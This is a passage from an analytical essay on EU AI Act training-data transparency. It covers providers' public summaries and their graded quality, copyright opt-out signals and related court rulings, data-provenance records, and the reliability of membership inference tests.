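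The Commission answers that Article 53 requires a "summary", and that listing individual works would go beyond it. This is persuasive for works, since a list of every page and image would have billions of entries, but less so for domains. A provider that can rank 2 million domains already has the complete list, which would take up about 40 megabytes at 20 characters a name. If the concern is that competitors would study the list, making the Commission's on-request service compulsory would give each publisher an answer about its own site without publishing the rest.

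However, more detail would not necessarily make the summaries more useful. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare such disclosures to nutrition labels and argue that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. A publisher can search a list of 200,000 domains for one name, but an ordinary chatbot user would learn almost nothing from it.

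### The first quality study

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) examined the first summaries to appear. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the study. They broke the template down into 242 metrics, each a question about one piece of information, such as whether the provider gives a contact address. The metrics fall into eight sections: the document as a whole (30 metrics), general information (54), public datasets (26), private datasets (27), crawled data (46), user data (14), synthetic and other data (28), and processing (17).

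An evaluator scored each metric 1, 0.5 or 0 and weighted the score by the metric's importance, and a second person checked the scores. The team combined the metrics into one percentage for transparency (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and another for usefulness (how easily people can obtain and understand the document). Questions that did not apply to a model did not count against it, but optional fields counted as compulsory, to reward providers that volunteered more.

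By 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began, the team had found five documents to assess.

| Model and provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% (A) | 97.14% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B, SpeakLeash | 88.02% (B+) | 71.11% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 86.97% (B+) | 94.74% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B, Hugging Face | 82.50% (B+) | 86.01% (B+) |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.30% (D) | 24.54% (F) |

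Microsoft did not label its file as a public summary. The team included it because it closely resembled the template and was in the model's repository, where people would look for one. The file scored zero on crawled data and on user data, and 3.7% for transparency on public datasets. Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

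The other four summaries had narrower faults. Hugging Face omitted the field for the commercially available models that generated its synthetic data and put the information in the next field, so it scored zero for usefulness in that section. SpeakLeash referred readers to outside papers for details of its public datasets and scored only 51% for the usefulness of its information on crawled data. Three of the four summaries scored below 75% for transparency in the general information section, with particularly low marks for clarity, although that section looks like the easiest part of the form.

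The scores measure how well a provider completed the form, not whether its answers are true. Checking that requires technical methods for tracing training data. The weights also reflect the judgement of the researchers, who acknowledge that they had not yet tested the framework with rightsholders, regulators or other users. Some of the high scores came from easy cases. Bria AI got full marks for transparency in every section on data sources because it reported training only on licensed data, about which the template asks very little. Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that good summaries are feasible and that the responsibility lies with providers. Their sample supports this for small, open projects, but is weaker evidence about companies that combine crawls, purchased archives and user data on a far larger scale.

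The team first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI but found none, so the sample did not properly include any such company. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) had made the same complaint in December about OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's third series. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of training data in their model cards, the documents that accompany a release.

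### What the large providers have published since

All six companies have published summaries for at least some of their models, and most of these summaries appeared shortly before or after enforcement began on 2 August 2026. In July, Maynard's personal blog, *EU AI Act Training Transparency*, counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers, with none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 and 30 July respectively, although it had released GPT-5.2 the previous December. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries by 7 August.

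The AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, contained 80 summaries by 2 December 2026. The grades below come from that list and use the same method as the study.

| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Amazon, Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
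| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Signing the Code does not seem to predict a good summary. Meta, which refused to sign, has the same grades as Anthropic, which signed all of it. The Lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which it found none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and several of IBM's Granite models. It calls this analysis preliminary, and some of these models may not need a separate document. The Commission lets one summary cover several models if the content would be identical, and the summary for a version built on an earlier model can link to the earlier summary and describe only the added data. In August, the Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. ByteDance, DeepSeek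 and Tencent have since published summaries, but Alibaba and Moonshot AI have not.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model reached the EU market. OpenAI ticks the top range for all four modalities: more than 10 trillion tokens, a billion images, and a million hours each of audio and video. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, without identifying the snapshots. To the yes-or-no question of whether it has licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI adds a third box, "Other", which it ticks, explaining that its partnerships may include access to non-public archives. It names its crawler, GPTBot, and gives a collection period that starts around March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. Either some of that material came from someone else's earlier collection, or the dates refer to something other than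 OpenAI's own crawling.

OpenAI lists kinds of site in the field for the most relevant domains, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services, but names no domains. Its answers about user data are hard to follow. It answers no to the question about interactions with "the AI model" and yes to the one about its other services, then gives ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, as examples of those services. These answers make sense together only if "the AI model" means GPT-6 Astra itself, which had no users before its release. OpenAI gives more detail about synthetic data, naming GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources alongside unnamed specialised models.

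Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July, has similar gaps. Anthropic puts its text and image data in the top size ranges and reports no audio or video. It confirms having licences with rightsholders and describes its other private datasets as "covering diverse domains and content types". Its crawler, ClaudeBot, collected data from March 2024 to July 2026. For the domain list, Anthropic mentions technical documentation, open-source software, reference works, document sharing and mathematics, along with "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net". It does not name the models used to generate its synthetic data. It does disclose that some of the corpus came from "acquired physical texts", which outsiders could not have learned from crawler traffic, and that it may use data from employees' use of internal models.

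AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary 56% for transparency and 49% for usefulness overall, but only 24% for the usefulness of its information on crawled data. The summary meets the standard in describing the crawler but not in describing what it collected. The newspaper in the example could use either company's summary to identify the crawler, search its own server logs for it and block future visits. It still could not learn whether the company had trained a model on its articles, even if its site was the largest in the crawl.

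The clearest failure across the large providers' summaries is the lack of domain lists. In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The template requires such a list, and the Commission promises one to rightsholders in its General FAQ on the template, so a few categories of site seem unlikely to satisfy the duty. The Lab also found that Mistral had not named its crawler, so site owners cannot block it by name, and that xAI had not mentioned removing child sexual abuse material in the section on illegal content. Google covered whole families of models in one document even where the models differed significantly. Many summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI, for example, had linked its own from a general help page on the Act, separate from its model documentation. Blankvoort and colleagues had recommended that the AI Office host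 all summaries on one portal, which would make them easier to find. According to the Lab, the AI Office is now investigating compliance with the duty.

### California's disclosure law

California has a comparable law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems released since January 2022 and offered to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The question about copyrighted works is more direct than anything in the EU template. But California has no standard form and no rule for listing domains, and the law sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law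 forces it to speak and to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted statements under the law, which describe their sources mostly in broad categories, much as their EU summaries do.

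## Copyright policies and opt-outs from AI training

Even with a complete list of crawled domains, a publisher could not tell whether the provider had the right to copy its pages. That right depends mainly on a copyright exception in Article 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790.

Copyright gives rightsholders the exclusive right to copy a work, and a developer makes at least one copy whenever it downloads a page for training. Article 4 of the EU Copyright Directive allows copying for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form". Companies may use this exception for profit, without paying, if they have lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not reserved the right to mine it. For content on the public web, the directive gives machine-readable means as its example of an appropriate way to reserve this right.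 A separate exception in Article 3 lets research organisations mine works for scientific purposes, and rightsholders can't opt out of it.

The copyright directive was adopted three years before ChatGPT was released, and IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* suggests that legislators may not have fully anticipated what language models would do with copyrighted works online. The AI Act nevertheless builds on the directive. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting rightsholders' reservations under Article 4 of the directive. A rightsholder can therefore sue a provider in a national court for infringement, and the Commission can separately fine the provider over the same crawl for lacking a proper policy.

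### The Code's copyright measures

The Code of Practice published by the European Commission turns the duty into five measures. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory describes its policy in a single document and assigns responsibility for it within the company. The Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary, so a rightsholder may never see the policy.

Under Measure 1.2, which covers lawful access, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls or other technical barriers when they crawl the web. They also promise to exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. *Rättighetsalliansen's Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* objected during drafting to the requirement that a court or authority recognise a site as an infringer first. The Swedish rightsholders' group pointed out that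 court cases are slow and pirate sites numerous, so AI companies could scrape any site that no authority had yet dealt with. The final text keeps this requirement.

Measure 1.3, on rights reservations, requires signatories to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, a text file in which a website's operator states which crawlers may fetch which parts of the site. The file is only a request and does not technically block crawlers that ignore it. Signatories must also respect other machine-readable signals if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used and generally agreed in discussions at EU level. They publish information about their crawlers and offer rightsholders automatic notice of changes. The measure encourages, but does not oblige, signatories that run a search engine to make sure that refusing training does not directly harm a site's place in search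 results.

Under Measure 1.4, signatories adopt proportionate technical safeguards to prevent their models from unlawfully reproducing training content in their output. A developer might remove duplicates from the training data, because models memorise repeated passages more readily, or block answers that match long passages of a protected text. Signatories also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn against such uses in the documentation.

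Under Measure 1.5, signatories name a contact point and accept electronic complaints from rightsholders and bodies that represent them, such as collecting societies. They must act on complaints "within a reasonable time", but the measure sets no fixed deadline. They can disregard a complaint that is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered.

The measures on access and reservations apply only when a signatory crawls the web or has someone crawl it on its behalf. Communia's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) criticised this limit in the third draft, although that draft still included a measure on finding out about content that others had crawled. The drafters later dropped that measure. Under copyright law, a signatory that downloads a third party's dataset remains liable for any infringement, but the final Code does not specify what it should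 check.

### How a reservation gets lost

Suppose the regional newspaper from the earlier example published an article with a photograph in 2021. In 2024 it added entries to its robots.txt file to block OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. When either crawler next visits, it reads the file and does not copy the article. The reservation works only against those two crawlers, and only from the date the newspaper added the entries.

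Common Crawl may have copied the article in 2021. A provider that downloads the old snapshot in 2026 gets the text without visiting the newspaper's site. The newspaper can argue that this download is a new act of copying, so the reservation in force in 2026 should count. The Code gives no procedure for checking whether text in an old snapshot has since been reserved. Newer snapshots may contain the article too, because the newspaper did not name Common Crawl's crawler in its robots.txt file.

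If a reader pastes a newspaper article into a forum, crawlers check the forum's robots.txt file, which the newspaper can't edit. The provider's deduplication software may then keep the forum's copy and discard the newspaper's nearly identical original, so the provider's records show only a page for which nobody had reserved rights.

Opt-out signals outside robots.txt can disappear during processing. Extracting the plain text of a web page removes any signal in its code, and a signal embedded in a photograph is lost when a website's software resizes the image and discards its metadata. If another model rewrites an article as synthetic training data, the new text carries no opt-out signal.

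A provider can prevent some of these losses by keeping each document's web address and collection date, then checking the site's current robots.txt file before training. The Swiss AI Initiative used this method to apply opt-outs retroactively for its Apertus model, so it is feasible at least for developers that work with public data. The method does not help with the forum copy, which requires a signal attached to the work itself.

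### The Commission's list of accepted signals

Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes a fragmented set of competing opt-out protocols. They differ mainly in whether the reservation of rights applies to a location or to a work.

| Type of signal | Where the reservation sits | After someone copies the work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | A file on the website | Stays behind |
| TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) | Usually a file on the website, or the page's header or code | Usually stays behind |
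| Embedded metadata, such as IPTC PLUS or C2PA | In the image, audio or video file | Travels with the file until software removes it |
| Registry with content recognition | A database of works | Still applies if the software recognises the work |

In early 2026 the European Commission consulted interested parties on what to include in a list of generally agreed opt-out signals. It planned to settle the list through workshops and then review it at least every two years, according to CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. Signatories would have to respect the listed signals, and other providers would be expected to do so too.

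The participants disagreed at the first workshop, in June, and the Commission postponed the second. In *Copyright & AI*, a post on a technology trade association's blog, de Champris (2026) reported that the Commission had explored seven signals by September without reaching agreement. He considers all seven unfit for the purpose. He says embedded metadata can be altered, is routinely stripped and cannot reliably show who owns a work. He also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops. His employer has an obvious interest in a short list of signals, but his point about stripped metadata is sound. It applies at least as strongly to robots.txt, because a website's robots.txt file never accompanies copies of its content.

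Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports on a study for the Commission that examined a registry of opt-outs. The study found that recognition technology could help, because it can identify content even after someone has shared, reformatted or renamed it. A registry that used this technology would detect the forum copy of the newspaper article. It would also need to verify that people own the works they register.

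On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a new robots.txt entry that lets a site refuse AI training by all participating companies at once. The site addresses the entry to `__usage_ai-training` instead of a named crawler, then adds the usual lines allowing or disallowing parts of the site. Anthropic's Kelley submitted the design, as *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the robots.txt standard. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF.

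Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, expects that the new opt-out entry could become the de facto standard because of the size of its backers, all of which have promised to support it by 2027. Its main advantage is that site owners would no longer have to keep adding new crawlers to a list. But the entry covers only training, and Cooper notes that it offers no equivalent choice about search, even though Google and Microsoft dominate that market.

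Site owners also have to act again, because a general rule that bars every crawler does not count as a refusal of training under the draft (Cornelißen 2026, *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training*). When *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson 2026) described the plan on 1 November, none of the three companies yet honoured the signal. The newspaper would therefore be wise to add the new entry and keep the old ones.

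### What the courts have decided

**Kneschke v LAION.** Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, found one of his pictures in LAION-5B, a dataset of nearly six billion links to captioned images. LAION, a Hamburg non-profit, had downloaded the picture from a stock agency's website to check that it matched its caption. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloading. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim because the research exception covered the download, but remarked that a reservation of rights written in ordinary language might well be machine-readable.

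The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that the general mining exception protected LAION too, because he had not shown that software could reliably interpret such terms in 2021, when the download took place. It allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The ruling confirms that the exception can cover preparing a training dataset, but it also makes the validity of a reservation depend on the technology available at the time. Current language models read terms of use easily, so a provider crawling now can't safely rely on the ruling.

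**GEMA v OpenAI.** GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that their weights therefore contained copies. In its view, the text and data mining exception covers copies made for analysis, but not the lasting storage of a work in a model. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users who wrote the prompts, responsible for the output. The judgment was open to appeal.

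If higher courts agree, respecting every opt-out will not be enough to avoid infringement, because a model that has memorised a song would infringe even if the songwriter had never reserved any rights. An output filter would hide the copy without removing it. Developers of open-weight models would have a further problem because they distribute the weights themselves. But other courts may not follow the Munich court. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image model's weights did not store copies of its training images.

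*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on articles from its websites and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them in its answers. Its claim covers June 2023 to May 2024. The Hungarian court asked whether training falls under the publisher's rights or the text and data mining exception, and whether the chatbot's answers themselves infringe. The Court's Grand Chamber held a hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Google's law firm, Hengeler Mueller.

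Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he wants the Court to reject the training questions as hypothetical. Nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the press publishers' right covers. He still answered the questions and concluded that the exception generally permits training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) cautions that some of his views on the hypothetical matters are provisional.

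According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Szpunar's conditions for training exclude plainly illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large collections of pirated books). That is stricter than Measure 1.2, under which a site stays available for crawling until a court or authority has acted, so a signatory could follow the Code and still fail to meet the lawful-access condition. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid reservation of rights, and would also accept terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand them. He points rightsholders to the public summary to check whether a provider has respected a reservation, but the summaries published so far are little help because they name no crawled domains.

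He took a less favourable view of chatbots that retrieve articles to answer a question. Facts are free to use, but an answer may infringe if the chatbot bypassed a paywall or other effective barrier, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs the original. The provider is responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it failed to take credible and effective precautions. Measure 1.4 does not cover this situation because it addresses the reproduction of training content, and a retrieved article may never have been in the training data.

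The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating. If they accept Szpunar's advice on admissibility, the Court will decide only the questions about chatbot answers, and the law on training will continue to depend on national rulings for some time.

### Training outside the EU

Most large developers are American or Chinese and may do all their copying outside the EU. Under the European Commission's *Recital 106*, any provider that places a model on the EU market should have a copyright policy, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training took place. Otherwise, a provider could gain an advantage in the EU by training under laxer rules elsewhere.

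The objection to the recital is that copyright is territorial. A copy made on a server in Virginia falls under US law, which has no equivalent of the EU opt-out. Getty dropped its training claim in the London case for a similar reason, as it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar, argues that the recital creates more confusion than clarity, as reported in MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025). There is also a circularity problem, because Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and if that law does not apply to copying in Virginia, a provider could say it has nothing to comply with there. The recital can help interpret Article 53, but it can't create a separate duty.

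Defenders of the rule reply that the Act regulates the sale of models in Europe, not copying abroad. A foreign toy manufacturer has to meet EU safety standards to sell in the EU, and few people would say this applies EU law to its factory. This seems a good answer for enforcement by the AI Office, particularly because Article 53 mentions reservations of rights and would achieve little if providers could avoid them by renting servers outside the EU. It does not establish that the newspaper has a right to damages in a European court for copying in Virginia.

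Signatories are less able to raise the objection, because their commitment under the Code to obey robots.txt has no geographical limit. The Munich ruling may also help rightsholders overcome the objection. If a model's weights contain a copy of a work, running the model on a server in Germany could infringe copyright there, wherever the training took place.

### Who should bear the burden

Rightsholders object to having to opt out at all, because copyright normally requires users to ask permission first, as the Code's copyright chapter acknowledges. A freelance photographer whose pictures appear on 300 websites would need the cooperation of 300 operators to opt out everywhere. She can't reliably find out whether a provider has respected her refusal, and if she refuses after a model has been trained on her pictures, nobody can easily remove what it has learned.

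A news site that depends on Google for readers may also hesitate to restrict what Google does with its pages, for fear of losing search traffic. The Code encourages protection for search rankings but does not require it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, but Schrepel writes that no competition authority has found this.

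Developers reply that licensing everything is impractical. The large provider in the earlier example crawled 2 million domains. Negotiating for one hour over each would take about 1,200 people a year, and many pages have no identifiable owner. The payments could also be tiny. If the provider spent €100 million on licences and divided the money according to volume of text, the newspaper would receive €200 for its entire archive, which makes up 0.0002% of the data. Collective licensing through societies such as GEMA would cut the cost of negotiating, and dividing the money by quality might favour newspapers, but neither would make most individual payments large.

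In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a workable compromise, provided that reservations are standardised and machine-readable. Biga adds that copyright still protects creators when a model's output copies their work. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2025) went further, calling the draft Code's copyright rules unnecessarily restrictive. Some copyright scholars also doubt that broader licensing would benefit creators. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns of a "licensing economy" in which mostly non-European multinationals sell AI as a service while questions of consent and fair payment remain unresolved.

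The developers' argument is strong against a duty to license every page, but much weaker against a duty to track opt-outs. A provider already processes every document by machine and can record its address, date and reservation status at little extra cost. The photographer has no comparable way to follow her pictures across the web. Requiring providers to check third-party datasets for known opt-outs before training would shift that work to those best able to do it, while leaving the exception intact.

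## Technical methods for tracing training data

A provider can check old data against new opt-outs only if it recorded, while building the dataset, where each document came from. If no such record exists, or an outsider doesn't trust it, the main alternative is to test the finished model statistically. Such tests can work well for large collections of text but are poor at identifying single documents.

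### A working provenance record

Suppose a provider obtains one of the regional newspaper's articles from an old Common Crawl snapshot. A useful record of that article would contain roughly the following.

| Field | Entry for the article | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Web address and name of the snapshot | Finding everything from one site |
| Dates | Crawled in 2021, downloaded by the provider in 2026 | Checking which opt-outs applied |
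| Terms | No licence; robots.txt has barred GPTBot and ClaudeBot since 2024 | Deciding whether to keep the article |
| Hashes | One for the raw page, one for the extracted text | Detecting later changes |
| Filters | Name, version and result of each filter | Repeating or correcting the selection |
| Duplicates | Addresses of near-identical copies | Linking a forum copy to the original |
| Derived data | Translations, summaries or synthetic texts based on the article, and the model that wrote them | Removing descendants along with the original |
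| Use | Training runs, and number of times each one processed the article | Identifying the affected models |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string, so engineers can recompute the hash to check whether a file has changed since they collected it. For the same reason, an ordinary hash cannot match a newspaper article to a slightly altered copy, so developers find near-duplicates by comparing overlapping runs of words.

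Storing a provenance record for every training document is manageable. At 800 tokens per document, a dataset of 20 trillion tokens has 25 billion documents. Records of 500 bytes each would take up 12.5 terabytes, compared with about 80 terabytes for the text itself at four bytes per token. The harder problem is tracing data that a provider gets from someone else with an incomplete or incorrect history.

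### Audits of licences and web restrictions

The Data Provenance Initiative is a volunteer group of researchers and legal experts. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), traced the sources, creators and licences of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 collections. The group also built a tool that generates a "provenance card" for each dataset. The audit found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing in more than 70% of cases, and that error rates were above 50%. A developer who relied on the licence shown on a download page could easily breach the original terms.

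The group's second audit, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. One of these datasets is C4, a cleaned copy of part of Common Crawl from 2019. In the year to April 2024, new robots.txt rules restricted crawling of about 5% of all the text in C4, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling of 45% of C4. How much of C4 is validly reserved therefore depends largely on whether terms written in ordinary language count as a valid reservation, which is still unsettled in the EU.

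In December 2024 the group extended its work to nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the underlying content carried non-commercial restrictions. A provenance record therefore needs to include the terms of both the dataset and its original sources. The percentages are now two years old, and sites may have added restrictions since.

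### Membership inference

Membership inference is the attempt to find out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Most methods start from the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each actual token. Training on a text lowers the loss on it. But a standard cookie notice has a low loss whether or not the developer trained on that particular copy, because it is easy to predict.

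A tester therefore needs to compare the loss with a baseline, such as the model's loss on similar texts that are known not to be in the training data. Alternatively, the tester can subtract a reference model's loss on the same text, which *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes as calibration. If the tested model's loss is unusually low by comparison, the tester classifies the text as training data.

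Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed a more careful version, the likelihood-ratio attack. The tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and records each model's loss on the text. This gives two distributions of losses, and the tester then works out where the suspect model's loss falls in each:

ratio = probability of this loss if the text was in the training data ÷ probability of this loss if it was not.

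A ratio of 5 means that the observed loss is five times as likely if the developer used the text as if the developer did not. Carlini and colleagues also argued that researchers should judge a test by how many training texts it detects while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of other texts. A test can have a good average score even if it cannot identify any text with confidence.

### How often membership tests are wrong

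Many studies report AUC, the probability that a test scores a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Early studies of language models reported AUCs of 0.7 to 0.9, but many of these results came from a flawed comparison. Researchers had used older articles as the training texts and articles published after the model's training as the others, so a test could succeed by recognising the date.

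Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the flaw in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They replaced the older training articles with articles from the same period that the developer had held back from training. A leading test still reached an AUC of 0.7, although neither group of articles had been in the training data. When they compared training articles with held-back articles from the same period, the AUC fell to about 0.5.

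In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested membership inference attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. One reason they gave is that developers train on enormous datasets and process most texts only a few times, so each text leaves a weak trace. The other is that texts outside the training data can be hard to distinguish from those in it, since a new article may share many phrases with old ones.

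Better methods help only moderately. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models to run the likelihood-ratio attack on models with up to a billion parameters. The attack clearly beat guessing but stayed below an AUC of 0.7 under normal training conditions. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 tests on the OLMo 2 models, whose full training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. Two tests tied for the best AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, adjusts the loss for how far the text can be compressed. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than ordinary web pages. When the researchers stopped matching the texts inside the training data with those outside it, individual scores changed by up to 0.42,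 some rising and others falling.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the cleanest experiment so far. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and inserted one new document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. The original OLMo 2 model, trained on the same data without the insertions, served as a nearly perfect reference.

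For documents inserted once, the test detected 3.8% of training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Adding a second score raised this to 5.0%, and adjusting for the noise in each document raised it to 8.8%. No test without a reference model exceeded 1.6%. However, the test detected 52% of short, formulaic posts from a question-and-answer site when the researchers set a separate threshold for that site.

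In the same study, the detection rate for scientific papers rose with repetition, from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the groups with repeated papers were small. Later training to follow instructions left 89% of the average effect in place, so turning the model into a chatbot would not by itself remove the evidence.

### What a positive result means

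Suppose a test detects 5% of training texts and wrongly flags 1% of others, and a provider trained its model on 10% of the newspaper's 50,000 articles. The test would flag 250 of the 5,000 articles in the training data and 450 of the other 45,000. A positive result therefore raises the probability that the provider used an article from 10% to about 36% (250 of 700), so it's still more likely that the provider didn't use the article.

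The general rule is that a positive result multiplies the prior odds by 5, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate.

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 36% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 83% | 49% |

A negative result is almost no evidence that a text was left out of training, because the test misses 95% of training texts. How much a positive result shows depends heavily on other evidence, such as server logs or a domain list in the provider's public summary. Banaei and colleagues calculated similar figures for their test, which detects 3.8% of training texts. If 0.2% of the candidate documents were training texts, fewer than 1% of the flagged documents would be. If half of the candidates were training texts, 79% of the flagged documents would be.

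A copyright claimant may also need a list of the works used in training, which is harder to produce than a single yes or no. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from testing one document or a whole collection. Banaei and colleagues tried to produce such a list while keeping the expected share of false entries to 5%. Even when half of the candidates were in the training data, they identified none of the 4,832 training documents with the basic score and about 54 with the adjusted score.

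### Testing a whole collection

Weak signals add up if they point the same way. Dataset inference, the method that Maini and colleagues proposed for language models, combines them in four steps:

1. The publisher gathers suspect texts and a comparison set from the same source that the developer could not have used, such as unpublished drafts.
2. A tester runs several membership tests on half of each set.
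3. A simple statistical model learns from those scores which tests separate the two sets.
4. The tester applies this model to the other halves and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

With about 1,000 passages from each collection, the method distinguished training data from held-back data in every part of the Pile, a large open dataset. It gave no false alarms when both collections came from the held-back data. The significance threshold was fairly lenient, though, allowing a 10% chance of a false alarm in each test.

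Banaei and colleagues needed far fewer documents. With their nearly perfect reference model, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, at a 5% false-positive rate. With an earlier public version of the model as the reference, they needed 87 pairs. The newspaper has 50,000 articles, so a shortage of articles would not be the problem.

It would be hard to find a fair comparison for a test of whether a model was trained on particular documents. Banaei and colleagues found that adding some scientific papers to the training data also lowered the model's loss on papers they had not added, and that this effect was larger than the effect of including a particular paper. When they compared 13 unused papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more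 documents does not correct this kind of error.

Comparing a model's predictions on a published text and its unpublished drafts is also an unreliable way to test whether the model was trained on that text, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and fan pages, but never on the novels, would still predict "Harry Potter" far better than "Leo Osborne", because other web pages repeat details from the published books but not from unpublished drafts. They also argue that nobody can estimate how often a membership test wrongly indicates that a commercial model with secret training data was trained on a text, because that would require retraining the model without the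 text.

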